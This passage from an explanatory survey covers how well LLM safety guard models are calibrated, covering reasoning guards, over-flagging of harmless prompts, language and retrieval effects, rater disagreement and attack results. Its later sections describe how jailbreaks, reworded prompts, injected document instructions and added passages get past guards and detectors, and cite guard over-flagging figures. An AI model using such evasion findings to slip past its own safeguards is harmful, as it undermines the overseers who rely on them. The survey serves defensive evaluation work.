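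Confidence ratings that a model writes out are poorly suited to setting thresholds. *Reasoning's Razor* compared them with logit-based scores in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. When the model could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless content, it caught an average of 30.6% of harmful content using logit-based scores, but only 10.0% using written ratings. The model could give any rating from 0 to 100, but its ratings fell into coarse steps, so many items tied. An operator without access to the logits may therefore have ratings that match average accuracy fairly well but offer few usable thresholds.

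### Newer guard models

The four guards and six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison date from 2023 or 2024. The newest of the three reference models, gpt-5.4-mini, had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 19%. Its logit-based calibration is unknown because its logits are hidden.

*Safety Reconstructed* reports the calibration of more recent guards, averaged over seven datasets. The table also gives each guard's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the dataset on which its ECE was highest.

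| Guard | Average ECE | Log loss | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 | 0.269 (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.271 (BeaverTails) |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.50 | 0.305 (PHTest) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 | 0.295 (PHTest) |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 | 0.238 (PHTest) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 | 0.266 (BeaverTails) |

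Calibration has not clearly improved with newer releases. Llama Guard 4 has a higher average ECE than Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard has the highest in the table, although it was the best at ranking harmful content above harmless content. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest, at 0.088.

Llama Guard 4's log loss is above 0.69, which is what a classifier would get by answering 0.5 every time. By this measure, its scores were worse than scores with no information. Its ECE is close to NemoGuard's, so the difference in their log loss must come from how extreme Llama Guard 4's worst mistakes are. A few wrong verdicts with almost total confidence can have this effect.

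The guards' ranking by average ECE depends on which datasets are included. PHTest contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, so a guard's ECE there largely reflects its false alarms. Without PHTest, Qwen3Guard's average falls to 0.122 and Llama Guard 4's rises to 0.137, which reverses their order. Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, so some of its apparent overconfidence may come from applying a stricter policy than the datasets do.

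Studies report different calibration errors for the same guard on the same dataset. On OpenAI's moderation data, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 0.071 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.206 for WildGuard, while Liu and colleagues found 0.139 and 0.338. Differences in prompt format or item selection might explain these discrepancies. They are larger than most gaps between guards in the table, so comparing figures across studies is a poor way to judge which guard is better calibrated.

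Llama Guard 3 was poorly calibrated on BeaverTails in both studies, with an ECE of 0.323 in the earlier one and 0.266 in the later. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to respond more consistently to texts with the same meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of 0.229 on BeaverTails after one version of this training and 0.249 after another. IBM's Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated on the dataset before any extra training.

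For other current guards, researchers have measured errors but not calibration. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract information, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes. Averaged over the datasets, Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 7% of harmless items and missed 46% of harmful ones. These rates were 6% and 49% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and 10% and 59% for a small version of Granite Guardian.

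The attacks in Faulkner and colleagues' collection often contain nothing that a content policy forbids, which probably explains many of the guards' misses. The same version of Qwen3Guard also flagged about 20% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, so a guard can be overcautious about alarming words and still miss a type of attack that its policy does not describe.

Unfinished answers are also difficult to judge, because the same opening words can lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on the first 5 to 20 tokens of answers. It defined the correct risk for each opening as the share of 16 continuations by the answering model that a judge model called unsafe. On one dataset, with answers from Qwen3-8B, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 0.098 against this target, while the researchers' own guard, trained to predict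 that target, had an ECE of 0.025. These figures are not comparable with an ordinary ECE, because the target is an estimated probability that depends on both the model that continues the answer and the judge.

### Saturated scores

Na tested a reasoning guard, a 3-billion-parameter model that judges text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were saturated at 0 or 1. Na doesn't report the guard's expected calibration error (ECE), but we can estimate it roughly, because a classifier whose confidence is always 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. ResponseGuard, which detected harmful responses about as well as the reasoning guard, was wrong on 17.2% of cases. If the reasoning guard had a similar error rate, its ECE would be around 0.17.

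ResponseGuard's was 0.043. This guard converts the whole exchange into a list of numbers and compares it with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content. Each comparison has a limited range, so the difference between the "harmful" and "safe" logits stays between −10 and 10. Na did not test whether this design keeps the scores calibrated. The two guards also build on different language models, so the missing reasoning is only one possible explanation.

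Guards that do not reason can also give very extreme scores. *Safety Reconstructed* fed XSTest prompts to guards a tenth at a time and recorded the score at each step. Guards such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a single alarming phrase appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made the phrase harmless.

### Whether reasoning harms calibration

A guard that reasons first computes its score after it has written an argument for one verdict. With x for the input and r for the reasoning, the score is P(unsafe | x, r). It may be close to 1 simply because the reasoning ends by calling the content harmful, whether or not that conclusion is right. A score for the input alone would have to average over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

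P(unsafe | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r)

An operator could approximate this average by running the guard several times, but this would change little for the guard that Na tested. Two separately generated chains of reasoning led to different verdicts on only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images. The guard made far more mistakes than that, so it must have made most of them with both chains. The length of the reasoning also had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct.

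The best evidence that reasoning itself causes the problem comes from *Reasoning's Razor*, which ran the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the Llama guard described earlier produced many more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes had lower confidence. For QwQ-32B, which had no special safety training, reasoning cut the average share of harmful content caught at the 1% limit from 30.6% to 16.8%. When the models raised false alarms, the probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily, on average, as they reasoned, until it was close to 1.

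In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a simple classifier applied to one guard's internal activations gave "harmful" a probability of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This suggests that the guard had reached its verdict before it began to write, which is hard to reconcile with the steadily rising scores in *Reasoning's Razor*. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right. Reasoning may lead some models into error, while in others it may mainly justify a verdict already reached.

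In the same study, Na tested whether reasoning improves accuracy by training a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters on the same data with and without written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. At the 1% limit, a small classifier that does not reason caught 44.8% of harmful content, and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. This comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning because the two guards have different architectures.

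Other results favour reasoning. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions used to test for fabricated statements, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of fabrications at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms on this set, so few confident mistakes made the strict limit hard to meet. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%. Reasoning also improved the model's written confidence ratings, raising their average recall on safety benchmarks at the 1% limit from 10.0% to 15.5%. Studies in other fields disagree as well. *Reasoning's Razor* cites one that found better average calibration with reasoning and another that found frequent overconfidence, which sometimes worsened with longer reasoning.

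In Hu's results, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.109 and a false-alarm rate of 17%, compared with 0.368 and 85% for the ordinary model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in training and the ordinary one did unusually badly with this prompt. It does show that reasoning need not push every score close to 0 or 1. The reasoning model was wrong on 18.5% of items, so its ECE would have been about 0.185 if it had always been certain.

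Yet the reasoning model's confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong than that of Qwen2.5-7B, which made slightly more errors and had an ECE of 0.195. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.121 for the reasoning model and 0.096 for Qwen. The evidence against reasoning is therefore stronger for how well confidence ranks verdicts, especially at strict thresholds, than for average calibration. A reasoning model can have a fairly low ECE and still be as confident in some of its mistakes as in its correct verdicts.

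## Ambiguous content and disputed labels

Guard models make many mistakes on requests that sound dangerous but that careful readers who know the policy would agree are harmless. They also have difficulty with borderline requests, where the sender's purpose is unknown or the policy does not settle the case. Better training can help a guard that treats alarming words as a sign of harm, but people may disagree about whether a guard's decision on a borderline request was a mistake.

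### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this confusion with 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for applying different written policies, gives the example of asking how to kill a process, meaning stop a running computer program. Replacing "process" with "person" would turn the question into a request for help with murder. A guard that mainly reacts to the word "kill" would give both versions a high score.

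Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, quote another safe prompt, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" They compared several guards on XSTest, including Arbiter, which writes out the strongest harmless and harmful readings of a prompt before it decides. Their own LR-Guard compresses these steps into internal numbers.

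| Guard | False-alarm rate on XSTest | Miss rate on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 3% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | about 7% | 22.5% |
| Arbiter | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The false-alarm rates for the two Llama Guards can be calculated from their precision (the share of flags that are correct), their recall and the number of prompts of each type. All four guards flag a far smaller share of harmless prompts than the general-purpose Llama model in Hu's test, which flagged 97%. But the Llama Guards miss at least a fifth of the unsafe prompts.

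OR-Bench-Hard, a set of about 1,300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, is much more difficult than XSTest. *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, reports that WildGuard and GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard from 2025, flagged roughly three quarters of these prompts. WildGuard gave fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, but Llama Guard 3 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the five guards compared on OR-Bench-Hard. A good result on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a guard will handle other harmless prompts well. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their guards on similar examples.

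### Missing context and open policies

Many requests, like the security analyst's question about malicious software described earlier, fit both harmful and legitimate purposes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents Astroware AI's prompt guard, also lists journalism, legal analysis and historical research as legitimate purposes.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request without stating their purpose, and 200 of them intend harm. A guard that receives only the text must give all 1,000 messages the same score, and the calibrated score is 0.2. It would let 200 harmful requests through with a threshold of 0.5 and block 800 legitimate ones with a threshold of 0.1. Training on the text alone cannot remove these errors. The operator would need other information, such as proof that the sender works in security.

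This example assumes that harm depends on the sender's intention. A policy could instead forbid the answer no matter who asks, and then all 1,000 requests would violate it. Many policies do not specify which rule applies. A category name such as "cyber" does not make clear whether a guard should flag a defensive question. *CourtGuard* describes a narrow band of "safe but sensitive" prompts that human or automated judges can get wrong, for instance when deciding whether facts about a person are public or private.

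Datasets differ in what they label harmful, and a guard learns the standard used in its training data. Islam and colleagues trained one version of LR-Guard on data from WildGuard's developers. It flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in the test set from the same source, but 40% of those in another dataset, Aegis 2.0. The same version flagged only 4% of harmless XSTest prompts, so a simple reaction to alarming words is unlikely to explain the difference. More probably, some kinds of content labeled harmful in the WildGuard data are labeled safe in Aegis 2.0. A version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16% of that dataset's harmless prompts.

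### Gaps in the training data

A guard can also err near the boundary between harmful and harmless content because it was trained on few examples there. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that synthetic training sets often contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. A guard trained on such a set can classify nearly all of its training examples correctly by their wording.

Gaps in training data can make a classifier confidently wrong. For an early version of HaloGuard, its developers translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence.

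The developers then translated harmless examples as well, but the smaller of their two released models still gives many more false alarms in other languages:

| Language group | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |
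| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The English figures come from separate benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the other languages show more false alarms and fewer misses, as one would expect if their scores are too high for a threshold that suits English. A shortage of harmless examples cannot fully explain this, because they outnumber harmful ones in the final training data for every language group. The underlying language model may be less capable in some of these languages.

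*Membrane* offers more direct evidence that examples near the policy's line help. It tested the same fixed guard with and without a memory of contrasting cases. With the memory, false alarms fell from 56.9% to 33.5% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 16.0% to 9.1% on XSTest, while the share of harmful XSTest prompts blocked barely changed (89.5% and 89.7%). The guard could evidently separate many of these prompts once it had contrasting cases to compare them with. Some developers, including HaloGuard's, now write training examples specifically to fall near the policy's line.

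### Changing the language of a request

Disputed labels make it hard to say how many of a guard's apparent errors are real. One way to find errors despite this is to change the form of a request but not its meaning, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the correct label is.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how translation affects chatbots' own refusals, rather than the verdicts of separate guards. They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (models with particular settings) and collected ten answers to each prompt. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million answers. For 22 of the 61 configurations, the rate of unsafe answers was highest in English, although safeguards are commonly expected to be weakest in less widely used languages. But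 in languages such as Swahili and Javanese, models more often refused a prompt on one attempt and answered it on another.

Some translations changed the meaning of the prompt, such as one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming it. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in about 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was to handle safely in another language, although serious mistranslations accounted for some extreme cases.

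Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the prompts for ambiguity on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant benign. The dataset's creators had presented all 315 prompts as adversarial, but GPT-5.2 gave 45 of them (14%) a 4 or 5. One prompt asks how to prevent criminals from using the sender's credit card details. Refusing to answer it is a false alarm, but the benchmark counts the refusal as safe. The ambiguity ratings did not correlate significantly with the effect of translation, which suggests that unclear prompts did not cause the differences between languages.

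In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, such as sending an email. Each of the 1,220 test cases contains a user's request, the agent's earlier steps and a proposed action. The researchers translated the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left the rest unchanged. As a control, they changed only the spacing in the English request.

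ShieldAgent, a guard built for this task, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request into French changed verdicts more often than changing the spacing did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. For Amharic, the difference was 4.4 points. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

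The effect on a single request can be much larger than these averages. When a user asked in English for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps. It blocked 92% of the same steps when the request was in Turkish.

The direction of the change also differed between guards. With requests in Amharic, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model flagged 5.0 percentage points more safe actions, while a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model caught 7.4 points fewer unsafe ones. To compensate, an operator would have to raise the threshold for the larger model and lower it for the smaller one.

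Stable verdicts are not always a sign of good judgment. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages and even when the researchers removed the request, apparently because the agent's earlier steps were enough to decide the verdicts. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed, which the researchers treat as the guard's own noise. Whether such a guard blocks a case near the threshold depends partly on chance.

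### Mixing languages and adding documents

Many people mix languages within one message. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested how this affects a hate-speech detector, a small multilingual language model they had trained on English examples. They automatically rewrote English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, producing 3,017 test pairs, and checked a sample by hand. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review.

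The decision changed for 26.5% of the pairs. The share of posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. In one pair, the system allowed the English statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group but flagged the mixed version. The share of hateful posts that it allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. Scores therefore tended to rise for both harmful and harmless posts, so thresholds chosen on English posts no longer produced the same error rates.

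The flip rate is not directly comparable with rates for guards that only allow or block, because moving a post from "allow" to "review" also counts as a flip. The detector is also much smaller than current guard models, and the rewritten posts may not mix the two languages the way people do.

Adding harmless text to a harmful request can make a safety classifier miss it. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a miss. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict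 in 24% of cases.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,569 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. About 14% of verdicts changed, but here only a third of the changes made the verdict wrong, and false alarms fell overall. The harmless passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request was harmful. Guard scores calibrated on requests alone are therefore likely to be too low once the system adds documents.

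Adding documents also changed 8.4% of the guards' verdicts on responses. A single document caused much of the instability, and adding more had little further effect. Instructing the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases. However, when four of the five guards judged requests, the instruction also raised the proportion of changes that made the verdict wrong.

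### How much human raters disagree

These experiments show that guards are inconsistent, but the people who label safety data also disagree with one another. Most datasets give each item a single label, often the majority view of three to five raters, which hides the disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead published every rater's answers. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104 people in the United States who had each judged all 350 conversations.

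Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the rater's overall rating "unsafe". Under this rule, just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

The rule may exaggerate disagreement. If a rater had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and the mistakes were independent, they would rate a harmless conversation "unsafe" 28% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from errors, poor questions and unclear conversations.

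Trust and safety specialists also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority view in 34% of cases. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. A guard trained on the specialists' labels would therefore appear to give many false alarms if tested against the crowd's labels.

Agreement also varied by race and ethnicity. On one measure, Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did. On two other measures, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, although only 13 raters were multiracial. These figures measure agreement within each group, not whether one group considers more conversations unsafe than another. Aroyo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goyal and others in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings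 from people who belonged to neither group.

When opinion is divided, a small panel's label depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 40% of potential raters consider an item harmful. A random panel of five would then label it harmful about 32% of the time. Two such panels would give it different labels 43% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake.

### What a score should match

One response is to stop assuming that every item has a single correct label. On this view, a score of 0.4 is right if 40% of raters consider the content harmful, and researchers should measure calibration against the full distribution of ratings. Majority labels can make such scores look badly wrong. If a guard gives 0.4 to 100 items, and 40% of raters consider each one harmful, the majority label is "safe" for all 100, so the measured share of harmful items is zero and the guard appears to overestimate harm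 by 0.4. A guard that gave all of them 0.01 would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though 40% of raters considered each item harmful.

The Brier score, the average squared error introduced earlier, shows how disagreement limits what any guard can achieve. If a share p of raters call an item harmful and the guard gives it a score of s, the average over the raters' labels is:

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

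The guard can reduce the first term to zero by matching the proportion of raters who chose each label, but it cannot change the second term, which measures the raters' disagreement. For an item that divides raters 40 to 60, the second term is 0.24, almost as high as the score of 0.25 that a guard would get by answering 0.5 every time.

The opposing view is that a safety classifier enforces a written policy rather than predicting raters' opinions. If the policy allows jokes about men, such a joke is safe however many people dislike it. Raters who label it unsafe because they don't know the policy, or because they substitute their own views, are wrong. The specialists in DICES write the guidelines for raters, so on this view their labels should count for more than the crowd's.

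HaloGuard's developers used their own policy to judge 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a benchmark's label. They ruled that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of cases and the guard in 45.6%. They sided with the guard in 77% of its apparent misses, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

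That correction probably overstates the guard's performance. The developers wrote the policy and also judged the disputes, so some of the supposed labelling errors may only be differences between that policy and the benchmark's. They also reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so they would have missed any item that both got wrong.

Wrong labels could account for some of the overconfidence that researchers have measured in guard models. Suppose a guard model is right 99% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, the model will seem to be right only about 94% of the time.

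A written policy can settle many disputes, especially about content that only sounds dangerous. *CourtGuard* predicts that very few XSTest labels would change under the written policies of OpenAI or the industry group MLCommons if judges consider the user's intent. But a policy cannot settle every dispute, and HaloGuard's developers left 41 of the 1,420 cases unresolved even with a policy of 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories.

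The two views are easier to reconcile if the raters are trained reviewers who apply the operator's policy. The score can then estimate the share of reviewers who would find a violation. The policy remains the standard, and the score allows for cases that the policy does not settle.

Collecting several reviews of each item also lets operators distinguish a weak guard from an unclear policy, which they cannot do from ordinary calibration alone. Suppose a guard gives 100 items a score of 0.5. Reviewers might unanimously find 50 of them harmful and the other 50 harmless, or they might split evenly on every item. The guard is perfectly calibrated in both cases. In the first, it has failed to separate items that people can easily tell apart, and a better guard would help. In the second, its score reflects the reviewers' disagreement, and the operator needs to clarify the policy.

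## Calibration under jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get harmful help from a system despite its safeguards. An attacker can keep rewording the prompt until the classifier gives it a low score. Calibration measured on ordinary traffic doesn't protect against this, because it only describes how often content with a given score is harmful across the mix of requests in the test data, and the attacker's requests don't come from that mix.

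### Why the average fails

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic, where 100,000 requests a day score 0.02 and 2,000 of them are harmful. An attacker finds a way to disguise harmful requests so that they also score 0.02, and sends 50 of them. All 50 are harmful except any that lost their harmful meaning in the disguise, so their actual risk is nearly 100% rather than 2%. Yet the harmful share of all requests with that score rises only from 2.00% to 2.05%, so a calibration check on the day's traffic would not reveal the problem. If the disguise spreads and people send 10,000 such requests a day, the share rises to 11%, which the check would reveal.

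*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) gives a general identity for the content that scores below a threshold:

harmful share = average score + average of (true risk − score)

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that each score equals the share of harmful items among those with that score, then the harmful share of what it lets through cannot exceed the threshold. This bound applies to the population as a whole, and may not hold for one attacker's requests. If an attacker gets 50 harmful requests through with an average score of 0.02, the harmful share of those requests is 1, which is 0.98 higher than their average score. Conformal methods, which choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, have the same limitation, since a guarantee such as the one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) holds on average over possible sets of calibration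 data.

If the threshold is 0.5 and reviewers receive only cases scored between 0.3 and 0.7, they won't see an attack that scores 0.02. However, an attacker who stops at the first wording that works may end up just below the threshold, where reviewers would receive the case. Only measurements can show where successful attacks usually score.

### Liu and colleagues' attack experiments

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested guard models on 602 HarmBench conversations whose prompts include many kinds of jailbreak. The table compares the models' expected calibration error (ECE) on these prompts and on the responses to them with their ECE on HarmBench's undisguised harmful requests.

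| Guard | Undisguised prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.303 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.088 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.131 |

The jailbreaks worsened calibration most in the guards that were best calibrated on undisguised requests. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had calibration errors below 0.10 on undisguised requests, and both errors rose more than fivefold on jailbreaks. The original Llama Guard was already so poorly calibrated on undisguised requests that the jailbreaks made little difference, and the two Aegis guards were slightly better calibrated on jailbreaks. The two sets of prompts aren't matched one-to-one, so small differences mean little.

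All six guards were better calibrated on responses than on prompts, with an average ECE of 0.20 on responses and 0.51 on prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do. The mix of labels could also contribute, because every prompt in the set seeks harmful content, whereas some of the responses are harmless.

WildGuard's result is the best known from this experiment because it combined an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts with an ECE of 34.9%. The result shows that a good F1 can accompany poor calibration, but it is weak evidence that WildGuard was very confident in its mistakes. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, whatever the mix of labels. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so it accounts for at most about 13 of the 34.9 percentage points.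 Either WildGuard was far too unsure of many correct verdicts, or the two figures don't describe the same set of verdicts.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 on responses from Qwen to 0.373 on those from Koala, an early open chatbot, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 0.105 on Llama 2 to 0.494 on Solar. Liu and colleagues attribute some of this variation to training data, since Llama Guard was trained only on responses from Llama models. But the researchers computed each figure from only 33 to 69 responses sorted into 15 bins, so chance must have inflated many of the figures. WildGuard's ECE averaged 0.198 over the ten response models but was 0.131 on the whole set.

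### How confident detectors are when they miss

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the scores that three small prompt-injection detectors gave to the attacks they missed. One detector is from ProtectAI, and the other two are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas chose each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack.

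The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. They did best on jailbreaks, missing 1%, 8% and 14%, although the two Prompt-Guard-2 models also flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in that set. They did worst on instructions that were placed inside a document and redirected the model without harmful wording, missing 69%, 69% and 97%. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or lower.

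Part of this is explained by the thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that a detector misses must have a score close to zero. Biswas therefore checked how far below the threshold the misses fell, and found average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, or between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold. A reviewer who takes the cases just below a threshold of 0.004 might see some of these misses, but would see none by looking only at scores near 0.5.

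These attacks also show how a low overall ECE can hide a problem. When the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model judged documents containing scams or misinformation, its ECE was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up only 60 of the 838 items, and 0.907 × 60/838 is about 0.065, so even an error this large adds little to the overall ECE. Biswas proves that if a detector gives m attacks in a set of N items a score near zero, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE, so ten such misses in 10,000 items add at most 0.001.

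The 0.907 figure can also mislead. It means the attacks scored about 0.09 on average, when a perfect detector would have scored them 1. But the threshold was 0.004, and the detector caught 78% of them. As with the class-conditional measures described earlier, the miss rate is more informative.

A missed attack matters little if it doesn't work. Biswas ran the injections against two Qwen models that had no other defence. About two in five succeeded, with no clear difference in success rate between the injections the detectors had missed and the ones they had caught.

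### Recall under attack since 2025

Few later studies measure ECE under attack, as Liu and colleagues did. In *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of any guard on general safety benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether its advantage holds against jailbreaks. Most newer studies instead report how many attacks a detector catches at a limited false-alarm rate.

Safety classifiers now often perform well on familiar kinds of jailbreak. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which introduced Arbiter, reports that Arbiter missed 3.9% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak dataset and that about 99% of its flags were correct. Arbiter was not trained on WildJailbreak, though some of the people who created that dataset also created some of Arbiter's training data.

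Frequent retraining also helps. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications instead of new human labels cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. Meta's PromptGuard, which did not adapt, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks even when allowed to flag 1% of harmless requests.

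This method works because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could still recognise most new ones and learn from them. If it confidently classifies an entirely new attack as harmless, it will add the attack to its training data with that wrong label. The study assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to avoid it.

Results are much worse on attacks that a detector has not learned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, such as its activations, on twelve families of published jailbreaks. They applied each detector to four open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With false alarms limited to 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the families. Yet many of them ranked attacks well, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher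 than a random harmless prompt. One detector, MTK, reached an AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3 but caught only 17% of attacks at the 1% limit. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic.

The thresholds were unreliable. When the researchers set them to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless requests from real users. Setting the thresholds on real requests fixed most of this but also lowered the share of attacks caught. *SALLIE* (2026) presents another detector of this kind with a similar problem. One version flagged at most 0.1% of harmless text during validation but 6% in testing.

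Averages over attack families also hide complete failures. The same version of SALLIE missed all 140 attacks from one source, while a version built on a different language model missed none. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught between 49% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference data can improve detection of that attack, but it sometimes reduces detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this for MTK on Llama 3, detection of one attack family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the targeted family and lowered the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

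Published scores may overstate how well detectors handle new attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset. A separate classifier could identify which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time, so the probes could have succeeded partly by recognising the source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and found a gap of 57 percentage points between one guard's results on public benchmarks and its results on new prompts.

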